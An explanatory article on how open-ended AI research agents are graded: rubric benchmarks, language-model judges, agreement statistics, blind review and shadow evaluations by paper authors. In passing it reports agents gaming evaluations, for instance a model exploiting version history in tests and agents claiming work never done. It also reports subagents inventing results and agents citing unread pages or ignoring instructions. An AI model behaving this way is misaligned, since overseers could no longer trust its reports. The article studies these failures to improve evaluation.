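# Grading open-ended AI research agents when there is no reference answer or path

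## What open-ended research agents do and why there is no answer key

A research agent is an AI system that takes a question, searches, reads, codes or runs experiments over many steps, and writes up a result. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit all offer deep-research agents, which mainly search sources and write reports with citations. Other research agents run experiments and write scientific papers. To compare these systems or train better ones, people have to grade what they write, but nobody has the correct answer to most of the questions users ask them. Developers and researchers instead have language models work through a checklist, ask human experts to read the report, or check whether the research behind it was sound.

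### From question to report

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces a research agent's work to three actions. A search sends a query and returns a ranked list of titles, web addresses and snippets, the short extracts shown under each search result. A fetch takes an address and returns the page. A stop ends the gathering, and the agent then writes its report from what it has collected. The agent chooses each action based on everything it has seen so far. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that commercial and open-source systems are converging on the same cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing.

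An agent in this loop can cite a page without opening it. A search result includes a title, a URL and a line of text, which is enough to write a citation that looks credible.

After a run, a grader can examine three things: the report, the sources it cites, and the working record, meaning the queries, the pages opened, and any code, logs and result files. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome. An agent that books flights may write "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A grader has no comparable database to check a report on economic policy against.

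### Known answers and known paths

Some tasks have a reference answer, a known correct result, but don't prescribe how the agent should find it. *K-BrowseComp* (2026) has 300 questions about Korean subjects, each with one short, stable answer that is hard to find but easy to verify. Programming tasks are graded in a similar way, by whether the code passes its tests.

Literal comparison can fail even when there is a reference answer. Anthropic reports that the grader for the CORE-Bench benchmark rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark. After researchers fixed the grading and several ambiguous tasks, and ran the model in a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%. Checking an answer against a reference also doesn't show how the agent reached it. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 programming runs that had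 passed their tests and classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", runs that reached working code through blind retries, loops or missing verification. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models.

Other tasks come with a reference trajectory, a sequence of steps defined in advance as correct. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models pick the right software tools for jobs such as planning a trip. It measures exact match, which is whether the agent called precisely the listed tools, and inclusion, which is the proportion of listed tools it called. These measures work because the researchers deleted tools that duplicated one another, such as rival flight-search services, so that each job had only one correct path. Nobody can remove the duplicates from the web, where a dozen pages may report the same statistic.

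Open-ended research questions have no reference answer or reference trajectory. Several different reports can validly answer the same question, and a single reference answer rarely captures all the relevant knowledge, according to *DRBench Pro* (2026).

### An invented example: the four-day week

The following case is invented, including every study and figure in it. A user asks a research agent whether a four-day working week raises output. The agent runs three times and writes a report each time.

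In the first run, the agent looks for companies that have tried the shorter week and reads the published evaluations to see how each firm measured its output. Its report, the *trials report*, concludes that office-based firms mostly maintained their weekly output. It warns that these firms volunteered, and that firms expecting trouble probably stayed away.

In another run, the agent consults production records from factories and call centres. It calculates that a firm cutting one workday in five needs 25% more output per hour to keep weekly output the same (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25), and finds few workplaces that come near that. In the resulting *shift-work report*, it concludes that weekly output falls wherever people have to staff a machine or a telephone line, and leaves the question open for offices.

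Both reports are sound. Each cites about thirty sources, two of which appear in both. The reports cover different employers, so their conclusions don't contradict each other, but reading only one would leave a different impression from reading only the other.

The remaining report is the shortest and the best written. It states that a four-day week raises weekly output by 8% and cites a study of a furniture maker. The agent never opened the study's page and saw only the search snippet, which read "output up 8% under four-day week". The page gives 8% as the rise in output *per hour*. With a fifth fewer hours, weekly output is 0.8 × 1.08 = 0.864 of its old level, a fall of about 14%. We call this report the *snippet report*.

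### Why matching fails

Suppose a grader writes "output rises" as the answer key for this question. The snippet report then passes and both sound reports fail. Using the trials report as the key is hardly better, because the shift-work report would lose marks for covering factories.

Matching the steps to a reference works worse. A grader who takes the trials run as the reference trajectory will find almost none of its pages in the shift-work run, and real agents diverge at least as much. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's deep-research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. For each pair of reports, they divided the number of shared web addresses by the number of distinct addresses across both. The median was just over 0.01. A typical report cited 79 addresses, so two typical reports shared one or two.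 The people, products and organisations named in the reports overlapped more, at 0.12, which suggests that the agent's coverage of the topic was more consistent than its choice of sources.

That result comes from one system and one prompt, and different web addresses can carry the same fact, so the evidence probably overlapped more than the addresses did. But *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, found the same tendency in tools from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Even with the most consistent tool, roughly 70% of the references changed between any two runs of the same prompt. When an agent's own path varies this much between runs, another agent's path is a poor standard for grading it.

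Graders have tried allowing more than one route. *AuditKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for evaluation, lets a tester list several valid routes and scores the run against the one that fits best. Its documentation describes the result as optimistic and not independent evidence of success, because the software chooses the route based on the run itself. Sahoo and colleagues merge several successful runs into one branching map of good strategies. This requires knowing which runs succeeded and having at least five successful runs per task, and 13 of their 60 programming tasks had too few. For the four-day week, no test exists to identify which runs succeeded.

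*DynSTEER* (2026) objects that matching against a single path penalises legitimate exploration. Anthropic calls checks on a fixed order of steps "too rigid", and Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, written for developers of coding agents, advises against enforcing a rigid tool sequence on complex tasks.

The steps still matter. A process-soundness check tests whether an agent's steps justify its conclusion, without prescribing the steps. For example, whatever route an agent takes, it should open a page before reporting what is on it. The agent in the snippet run didn't, and real agents sometimes don't either. Yu and colleagues gave two models 100 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark about hard-to-find facts, and found agents relying on snippets in 17 runs with one model and 20 with the other. Among 100 long reports from each of two deep-research systems, 25 from one and 80 from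 the other contained material that the retrieved sources did not support. A language model, GPT-5, assigned these labels, so the counts include its mistakes.

### Four ways a report can go wrong unnoticed

*Gaming* means raising a score without raising the quality that the score should measure. Suppose the grader uses a rubric, which is a list of criteria each marked as met or not met, and one criterion is a discussion of limitations. The snippet report could get credit for a paragraph saying that results may vary and more research would help, even though the paragraph would fit any subject and the 8% would still be wrong. Gaming can also happen outside the text. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the version history left by earlier attempts.

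A *fabricated citation* is a reference to a source that does not exist. The furniture study exists (within the example), so the snippet report's citation of it is not fabricated. If the report had also cited a nonexistent follow-up study at the same firm, that citation would be fabricated.

*Misattribution* is citing a real source or number for a claim it does not support. In the case of the 8%, the link works and the figure is on the page, so a checker that only confirms that the source exists, or searches the page for the number, will accept the claim.

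A *hidden shortcut* is a step that the agent skipped, replaced or selectively reported in a way the final report does not reveal. The snippet report cites the furniture study as though the agent had read it. An agent with payroll data might run the comparison six ways and report only the one that showed a gain. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) calls this post-hoc selection bias and found it in systems that automate scientific research. It also found badly chosen benchmarks, misused metrics and data leakage (test material in the training data). *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a more blatant form, in which agents claimed work they had never done.

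These faults need different checks. A library search exposes a fabricated citation, but someone has to read the source to catch a misattribution. A hidden shortcut may leave no trace outside the working record. If the furniture study had really reported an 8% rise in weekly output, the snippet report's claim would have been true and its citation correct, but the agent would still have been guessing. Gaming is the hardest of the four to detect, because it becomes apparent only when the score and a separate measure of quality diverge.

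### Reliability and validity

Graders also need to be evaluated, for both reliability and validity. *Reliability* is the extent to which graders agree with one another, or one grader agrees with itself on a second pass. *Validity* is whether the score measures what matters. If two model judges (language models that grade another system's output) share a bias toward confident prose, they might both rank the snippet report first every time, which would make them perfectly reliable but their ranking useless.

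Raw agreement flatters graders, because two people ticking boxes at random will often tick the same ones. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed proportion of agreement and Pe the proportion to expect by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. To get Pe, as *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* sets out, multiply the two graders' overall rates for each category and add up the products. Say an expert and a model judge each mark the same 100 criteria:

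| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: met | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Expert: not met | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The expert and the judge agree on 80 criteria, so Po = 0.80. Each marks "met" 80% of the time, so chance alone would give 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is therefore 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. This low figure is fair because the judge caught only 10 of the 20 criteria that the expert found unmet, and a grader is most useful for finding unmet criteria.

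If each grader instead marks half of the criteria as met, and the two agree on 40 "met" and 40 "not met", raw agreement is still 0.80, but chance agreement drops to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.60. Kappa depends on how common a positive mark is, so values from tests with very different pass rates aren't directly comparable. The usual labels for kappa values deserve little weight. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, an orthopaedic study, uses the standard bands (0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial") but describes them as arbitrary. A kappa of 0.60 is "moderate" in that study and "substantial" in *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells*.

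A high kappa between judge and expert is evidence of the judge's validity only to the extent that the expert is right, and Anthropic notes that experts may disagree about whether a synthesis is comprehensive. A meta-evaluation, which tests the grader itself, can avoid this problem by planting errors. For example, a tester could change an hourly figure in the trials report to a weekly one and check whether the grader catches it. The tester knows the figure is wrong because they changed it, but a grader that catches planted errors may still miss the errors agents make on their own.

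### Three positions

Some researchers favor rubrics. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that experts can write down what a good answer to a particular question must contain, and that a language model can then check many reports against those criteria in close agreement with expert judgment. Others favor expert review. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that metrics fixed in advance cannot capture whether open-ended research made progress, but that people who have spent months on the same question can judge this in detail. Still others favor process checks. *TRACE* (2026) argues that a careless or lucky route can lead to a good-looking result, so a grader must examine how the agent reached it.

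Each method could catch the problem in the snippet report under certain conditions. A rubric would need an item separating hourly from weekly output, and someone would have to think of it beforehand. An expert on working time would have to find the 8% figure suspicious enough to look up. A process check would immediately show that the agent never opened the page, but only if the developer kept the log and let the grader see it.

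## Grading reports with rubrics and a language-model judge

The simplest way to have a language model grade a report is to ask for one overall mark, but this works badly. Models that mark reports one at a time tend to give nearly all of them high scores, as Du, Xu and colleagues noted in *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a benchmark of 100 research tasks. A rubric instead splits the overall question into many small ones, which are easier to settle than whether the report is good. For example, readers can check whether a report on the four-day week separates output per hour from output per week, and if they still disagree, they can point to the sentence in dispute.

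A model judge can answer these small questions for less than any panel of experts would cost. Du and colleagues paid about 13 cents to grade a report with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2025) paid between 50 cents and a dollar, including checking the report's factual claims against its sources. *DRBench Pro* scored 16 agents against 44,102 criteria, which comes to about 700,000 marks. A person spending one minute on each mark would need almost 12,000 hours.

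The marks are also repeatable. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, ran its judge five times over the same reports, and the overall scores had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 points out of 100. A developer can also use marks on individual criteria to trace a low score to its cause, which an overall mark alone would not allow. Sharma and colleagues found that three systems from 2025 rarely failed on clear communication, while missed implicit requirements and poor synthesis of sources together made up 45–50% of their failures.

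### From criteria to a score

Before grading can start, people or software must write the criteria. Sharma and colleagues used only people. One person drafted the question and its rubric, a second returned them with comments until both were satisfied, and a third who had not seen them before did the final review. Perplexity's experts drafted their rubrics with a language model, spending 45 to 60 minutes on each. *DRBench Pro* uses software to turn relations between topics in Wikipedia into criteria, so no person has to write them.

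Mei, Gu and colleagues argue in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that writing a rubric is itself a research problem. A model that sees only the question mostly writes checks for clarity and coherence, because it doesn't know which facts matter. Their system searches for facts and common mistakes before writing the rubric. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) instead trains the model that writes the rubrics on human preferences.

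Each criterion usually carries a weight. Sharma and colleagues use weights from −5 to +5. Criteria weighted +4 or +5 are mandatory, meaning that a report that fails one is fundamentally flawed, and those weighted +1 to +3 are optional. A negative criterion describes a fault, and a report with that fault loses the points. *DRACO* sets much harsher penalties, down to −500 for dangerous medical recommendations. Its largest reward is +20, so a −500 penalty cancels the points from 25 criteria with that reward.

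Small differences between positive weights may matter little. Du and colleagues tested how often their grader and human experts preferred the same report in a pair. The grader agreed with the experts on 71.3% of pairs with weights and 71.1% without them.

Sharma and colleagues then give the judge the full report and one criterion at a time, and instruct it to rely only on what the report contains. The judge returns a verdict, its reasons and supporting quotations. It doesn't receive the sources the report cites, so it can't discover that the furniture study's 8% was a rise in output per hour. That requires a separate citation check, which Du and colleagues add, as do Han and colleagues.

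Verdicts come in two levels (met or not met) or three, with "partly met" in between. Sharma and colleagues combine them as follows:

S = Σ(w × m) / Σ(w, positive weights only)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and m is 1 for met, 0.5 for partly met and 0 for not met. The denominator leaves out negative weights, so a report scores 100% if it meets every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults.

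The rubric for the earlier four-day week example has three criteria. The trials report includes weekly output but omits the explanation that keeping it steady in fewer days requires more output per hour, so it partly meets the +5 criterion.

| Criterion and weight | Trials report | Shift-work report | Snippet report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates output per hour from output per week (+5) | Partly met | Met | Not met |
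| Warns that the firms in the trials volunteered (+3) | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Gives one figure for every kind of workplace (−4) | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Score with three levels | 5.5/8 = 69% | 5/8 = 63% | −4/8 = −50% |
| Score with two levels | 3/8 = 38% | 5/8 = 63% | −4/8 = −50% |

The order of the two sound reports depends on whether the judge can give half marks, but the snippet report comes last either way, as a grader would want. *DRACO* would also raise the −50% to zero because it limits scores to between 0 and 100%, so a worthless report and a harmful one can get the same score.

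The +5 criterion can also be gamed. The snippet report would have earned those five points if it had included one sentence on the difference between hourly and weekly output, even with the 8% left uncorrected.

### ResearchRubrics: agreement, wording and scores

ResearchRubrics, a benchmark by Sharma and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt to have people write all the criteria. Its 101 prompts cover subjects from machine learning and history to consumer advice, and each has between 20 and 43 criteria, for a total of 2,593. The work took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per prompt. The "experts" who wrote the criteria had strong backgrounds in science or engineering and worked on subjects they knew, but they weren't specialists in each question. Their rubrics can therefore capture what a well-informed person would want from a report, but may miss things a specialist would notice.

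Sharma and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges by comparing their marks with those nine people gave to 303 reports. They measured agreement with macro F1. For a verdict such as "met", F1 combines the share of the judge's "met" marks that the human agreed with and the share of the human's "met" marks that the judge also gave. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for all the verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one.

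With two levels, macro F1 was between 0.72 and 0.76, with Gemini highest. The paper calls this "substantial" agreement, which is generous. Macro F1 doesn't correct for chance, but if the judge and human mark "met" equally often, it equals (1 + κ) / 2, so 0.72 to 0.76 corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.44 to 0.52. Errors in both directions can partly cancel out over 2,593 criteria, so this agreement may be good enough for comparing systems, but it is a weak basis for trusting any single mark.

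With three levels, agreement fell to between 0.53 and 0.57. Part of this drop comes from adding a third verdict, since random marking would score about 0.50 with two equally common verdicts and 0.33 with three. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell reports apart. The judges agreed with people more often on mandatory criteria and somewhat less often on citations and synthesis.

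The wording of the criteria affected the results. Adding a few examples in brackets to a criterion raised two-level agreement by 0.01 to 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement. Having a language model rewrite each criterion in more detail lowered it by about 0.20, from 0.76 to 0.56 for Gemini's reports. Sharma and colleagues attribute the drop to shifts in meaning and emphasis, which seems right. The rewriting model was told to add facts and conditions, at a length of around 100 words, so the judge was often marking a stricter criterion than the original. This limits what the result can prove about judges, but it is still a good reason to keep criteria short.

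Longer reports scored somewhat higher. For Google's and OpenAI's systems, whose reports averaged about 7,500 and 6,300 words, the correlation between length and score was between 0.24 and 0.28. Long reports may meet more of the criteria, or the judge may favour length itself. Sharma and colleagues say that only an experiment comparing reports with equal information at different lengths could separate the two explanations. Either way, a rubric of mostly positive criteria gives an agent little reason to leave anything out.

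The often-quoted result that the best systems score under 68% dates from 2025, when Google's agent led with 67.7% under three-level marking and 61.5% under two-level marking. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Meituan, reports two-level scores for September 2026 of 79.8% for Meituan's own system, 74.2% for OpenAI's, 72.9% for Anthropic's and 64.9% for Google's. The fair comparison is between the top two-level scores, which rose 18 points in about a year, from 61.5% to 79.8%. Meituan ran most of these tests itself and averaged only over the reports that received complete grades, so small gaps between the systems mean little. It also builds training tasks with similar rubrics, so some of its lead may come from practice at satisfying rubrics.

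### Where the standard comes from

In Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, the standard is the judgement of whoever wrote the rubric. Other benchmarks take their standard from an existing report, published articles, professional norms or real users' requests, and the choice of standard affects what a score means.

*DeepResearch Bench* compares each report with another report. In its grading method, called RACE, the judge model writes the criteria for each task itself, under four headings: comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. It also sets the weights, averaging the weights for the four headings over several attempts. It then marks the new report and a reference report side by side. The reference reports come from Google's deep-research agent as it was in April 2025. The final score is the new report's weighted mark divided by the sum of both marks:

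RACE score = new / (new + reference)

A score of 50 (after multiplying by 100) therefore means "as good as the reference". Google's 2025 agent scored 48.9, about what one would expect of a system compared with its own earlier output. The formula also limits how high a score can go. If the judge gives the reference 8 out of 10, a report with full marks scores only 10/18, or 55.6. The leading entry had a score of 56.0 in September 2026, so scores have little room to rise unless the judge marks those old references well below 8.

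Du and colleagues tested RACE on 50 Chinese-language tasks, with reports from four agents and three expert markers per task. The judge matched the experts' preference on 58.9% of pairs when asked for a direct score, and on 71.3% with the full method. Removing the reference report from the full method lowered agreement to 66.6%, and using the same fixed criteria for every task lowered it to 68.3%. The experts agreed with one another on only 68.4% of pairs, which limits how closely any judge could match them.

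Averaged over all tasks, RACE's scores for the four systems had a correlation of 0.995 with the experts' scores, but the direct question did almost as well, at 0.989. Ranking four products over 50 tasks is much easier than judging which of two reports on one question is better.

Sharma and colleagues object that this method is circular, because language models write both the criteria and the reference. *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead bases its criteria on 132 articles written by experts. A language model extracted the articles' main points as criteria, and expert review took over 400 hours. The benchmark has 9,430 two-level criteria, about 71 per task. Agents may not use the source article, and a criterion scores −1 if the agent supports the point by citing that article.

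In January 2026 the best systems met fewer than half of these criteria. In September Meituan reported 51.4% for its own system, and the top score on Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard, which covers 130 of the tasks, is 56.1%. All four systems in Meituan's comparison met over 80% of the criteria on presentation but under 47% of those on finding information.

Han and colleagues instead base their rubric on professional norms, distilling 80 reporting standards from 20 fields into 101 items. The judge marks every report from 1 to 10 on each item, whatever the subject. Using the same items throughout allows comparison across topics, but they can't include the facts specific to each topic, so an expert also writes guidance for each of the 50 tasks, listing what an adequate report should cover.

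Han and colleagues used this design to test the central claim for rubrics, that many small criteria work better than a few large ones. They collected two expert ratings for each of 45 reports and added the parts of the method one at a time, averaging the results over five judge models.

| What the judge received | Correlation with experts | Pairs ranked as experts did | Agreement among judges (alpha) |
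|---|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall mark | 0.63 | 68% | 0.46 |
| Broad dimensions | 0.66 | 77% | 0.32 |
| 101 detailed items | 0.64 | 76% | 0.33 |
| Detailed items and expert guidance | 0.73 | 84% | 0.55 |

Splitting the dimensions into 101 items did not improve the judges' agreement with experts, and the five judges agreed with one another less than when they gave one overall mark. Agreement with experts improved when an expert told the judge what to look for in the particular subject. Du and colleagues also got better results with criteria fitted to the task than with fixed ones, though their fixed criteria still did much better than a direct question. Both studies are small, and neither separates the effect of the criteria's size from other factors. Together they suggest that a rubric's value depends more on the subject knowledge in it than on how finely it divides the question.

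*DRACO* bases its tasks on real user requests. Perplexity sampled 1,000 difficult requests from September and October 2025, choosing ones where the user had been dissatisfied. A language model removed personal details and made the requests more specific. For example, a terse query about the industrial automation market became a four-part assignment on Saudi Arabia from 2015 to 2025, with preferred sources. The final 100 tasks have 3,934 criteria, about half of them on factual accuracy. For about 45% of tasks, the rubric went back to its author for revision because Perplexity's own agent had scored above 90%.

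Perplexity's agent also won, with 70.5% in its best version. That deserves some suspicion because Perplexity built the benchmark, although sending back the tasks its own agent found easy should, if anything, have put that agent at a disadvantage. The choice of judge affected the scores far more than random variation did. The same reports from the winning system scored 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4% with GPT-5.2.

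*DRACO* describes the ranking as stable across the three judges, and the top four did keep their order, but one pair lower down switched places. Gemini scored OpenAI's o3 agent 5.4 points above Claude Opus 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored it 9.3 points below. A Claude judge favouring a Claude model suggests bias towards its own family, but GPT-5.2 also scored Opus slightly above OpenAI's agent, so bias can't be the whole explanation. Because the choice of judge can change which agent scores higher, a rubric score means little unless the judge is named.

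### Answers the author did not foresee

Whoever writes a rubric decides in advance what a good report contains. A report that reaches a sound conclusion from evidence the rubric's author never considered gets no credit for that evidence, and loses points for whatever it left out. The shift-work report, for example, lost three points for not warning about volunteers in trials that it never used. The rubric's criteria therefore act as a reference answer, which open-ended questions were supposed to do without.

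*DeepResearch Bench II* is the benchmark most at risk of penalizing a useful report for omitting a particular finding. Its software documentation requires each criterion to encode "the actual answer, not just a vague topic", and gives the example "states that X increased from A to B between years Y and Z". Mercor says a report earns credit only by independently rediscovering the source article's findings. Meituan describes a long report on portfolio management that lost marks for omitting, among other things, CPPI (constant proportion portfolio insurance, a rule for limiting losses). Many useful reports on the subject would also omit it.

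The article's own author would score close to 100% by construction, but a different expert, writing on the same question without seeing the article, would surely miss many of the criteria. Li and colleagues interpret the result of under 50% as a substantial gap between AI systems and human experts, but the size of that gap depends on the other expert's score, which could be 90% or 55%.

*DRACO* reduces the problem by keeping only requests for which several experts would agree on what makes a good answer. This filter makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also removes the most open-ended questions.

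Defenders of rubrics can reply that a criterion should state only what every sound answer must satisfy. Li and colleagues do require their criteria to be essential, but their reviewers check whether the criteria faithfully represent one article, not whether every good report would contain them. Negative criteria fit this reply better, because an agent can avoid saying something false whatever approach it takes. In one of Mei and colleagues' examples, on the cost of running language models, a response should not claim that standard attention is O(n log n), which misstates how the amount of computation grows with the length of the text.

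A rubric can also make the less certain points optional, as Sharma and colleagues do. This only partly softens the penalty for missing them, because optional criteria still count in the denominator. With two mandatory criteria worth +5 each and ten optional ones worth +2 each, a report that meets only the mandatory criteria scores 10/30, or 33%. Reporting the mandatory score separately would solve this. It would also give a different account of what systems get wrong, since Sharma and colleagues found that most failures on implicit requirements were on optional criteria, which they didn't consider essential. Their instructions to the judge also help a little, by describing the examples in a criterion as "not exhaustive" and leaving the judge free to accept others.

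The most promising reply is to write criteria about reasoning instead of findings. In the four-day-week rubric, the author could replace the criterion requiring a warning about volunteers with "explains whether the workplaces studied resemble others". The trials report meets this criterion by discussing volunteers. The shift-work report meets it by leaving the question open for offices, so its score rises from 63% to 100%. *RubricAtlas* (2026) applies the idea on a larger scale by comparing expert reports on different subjects of the same type, collecting the recurring kinds of analysis, and checking whether a new report includes them.

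General rubric items are harder for the judge to apply. Anyone can check whether a report mentions volunteers, but deciding whether it explains the limits of its evidence well takes some knowledge of the subject, and a judge might accept a paragraph of stock caveats. Han and colleagues' results also suggest this, since their general items helped only when an expert supplied the specifics, which are again a list of what the expert expects to find. *RubricAtlas* leaves the validity of a report's arguments out of its combined score because its general rules for judging them need further validation. A report that completes every analysis on the list can therefore argue badly without lowering that score.

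## Grading by human experts

A grader using a general rubric must still decide whether a report's argument holds, and that takes knowledge of the subject. Supporters of expert grading want people who have worked on the question to make that decision.

In the four-day week example, the shift-work report lost marks because the rubric's author had been thinking about trials. A labour economist would see that production records are a sensible source, since they cover firms that never volunteered for a trial. The economist would also know whether the result matters. It may be obvious to a factory manager that output falls when a machine stands idle, but new to a minister. Experts can also weigh faults against one another. The snippet report's confusion of hourly with weekly output is worse than a dozen clumsy sentences because it invalidates the report's only conclusion.

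How well expert grading works depends on what the experts know and how long they spend. A conference can send an agent's paper to reviewers who don't know who or what wrote it. A specialist who knows that an agent wrote the paper can study it in depth. An organisation can also have its own staff score every new model on the same tasks.

### Blind peer review

Blind reviewers judge an agent's paper by the same standard as a person's, and they can't mark it down because a machine wrote it. In 2025 the developers of AI Scientist-v2, a system that generates, runs and writes up machine-learning experiments, submitted three of its papers for blind review at a workshop of the ICLR conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. That year the company Intology reported that ACL, a conference on language processing, had accepted a paper from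 its system Zochi. People had helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the referees.

Kirgis and colleagues, who describe both of these past results, doubt that acceptance was a good measure of research ability even at the time. Their main evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, whose organisers ran one experiment in 2014 and another in 2021 in which two separate committees reviewed the same papers. About half of the variation in review scores was subjective. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and repeating the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

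The last two figures describe the same disagreement. Suppose each committee accepts 24 of 100 papers, and they disagree about 24 papers. Each then accepts 12 papers that the other rejects, which is half of the papers it accepts. Kappa for these invented numbers is 0.34, slightly below the 0.38 for the model judge in the earlier worked example, where the split between passes and fails was similar.

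Because an agent can write papers cheaply, a developer can also submit many and announce only the acceptances. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.9²⁰). An acceptance therefore means little without the number of submissions. The AI Scientist-v2 reports that one of three submissions was accepted, but three are too few to estimate a success rate.

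Blind review also gives each paper little scrutiny. NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine the core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line. Conferences use software to match papers with reviewers, who may not know the topic. Kirgis and colleagues argue that someone with a few hours and no stake in the question might not establish whether a finding is correct, new and useful.

### Shadow evaluations

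A shadow evaluation starts from a good paper that is not yet public. An agent works on the paper's central question without seeing the paper, and the original authors then grade its work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the problem.

Kirgis and colleagues ran this test on two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The *Personas* paper is about whether researchers can break down a language model's stable patterns of behaviour into separate traits, then control them by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The *TabPFN* paper is about models that make predictions from tables of data. These models can lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples they work from. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls and stays silent when a change in the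 data does no harm. The authors worded both questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set the budgets.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of API credit for the model, further credit for GPU experiments, and access to a virtual machine and the open web. The team added the sixth day after both agents had submitted drafts that received "weak reject" ratings in the agents' own reviews. The team also fixed a software bug, and it asked the agents to rewrite their papers because the first versions were inscrutable.

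The authors rejected both papers:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

David Africa, an author of the Personas paper, objected that the agent had apparently hand-picked its five main traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. The results did not hold when the agent expanded the list to ten. The agent measured each trait mostly by counting words from a list associated with it. Africa called this potentially circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words whether or not its behaviour has changed in any deeper way. By the paper's own account, changing the weights also worked no better than an existing method in a fair comparison, which left Africa unsure what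 the new approach was for.

The TabPFN review shows most clearly what a specialist adds. The agent found that several signals from inside the model failed as alarms, and concluded that no internal signal could work. Viet Nguyen, a co-author of that paper, knew from experience that these signals fail, and so could confirm the narrow result while rejecting the general one as "proof by example". Nguyen also recognised the alarm that the agent proposed instead. The write-up described it in two inconsistent ways, and both versions had already been published. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the alarm scored 0.76 on synthetic data but only 0.60 on real data.

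Both experts were also impressed by the literature reviews and by the agents' ability to run hundreds of hours of experiments unaided. Both said their own early ideas resembled the agents' first hypotheses. Africa picked out one result as significant. Other researchers had found that training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training it only on the *style* of such answers did not.

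The team then read the logs to find where the research went wrong. The Personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, based on small tests, and never fundamentally changed course in the remaining days. Both agents left more than half of their API credit unspent. They also ignored explicit instructions, including the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected both papers without review. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failures to poor judgement about what is publishable, uncreative responses to setbacks, reluctance to start again, poor awareness of time and money, and increasing neglect of instructions. Some of their coauthors describe the cause differently, for example as faulty reasoning or as holding on to an early belief.

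To check that the software around the model wasn't to blame, the team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program. This agent did find a real-world dataset. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test its chosen solution or write it up. According to the team, it too made no novel contribution.

The team read the raw model calls and all the code, and found no significant reward hacking, by which they mean hiding or misrepresenting experiments or data to support a more compelling conclusion. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence contradicted those claims. Subagents (copies of the model to which the main agent delegates work) invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent had been told to double-check their work and caught all five. In a survey before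 the experiment, 7 of the 11 coauthors who answered the question had predicted selective reporting.

This finding depends on a narrow definition of reward hacking. Some collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was close to reward hacking, because it lets the agent finish a paper with less work. Africa, reading only the paper, thought the results were clearly a product of choices made after the fact. An agent can make such choices openly, so the log analysis doesn't refute that criticism.

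### Human and AI reviews of the same papers

While they worked, the agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers. One was a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. The others were outside tools, including the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. In fifteen rounds the subagent never recommended acceptance, but its usual verdict, "weak reject", was milder than the experts' verdicts. The Stanford tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave these recommendations too much weight and cited them in their final reports.

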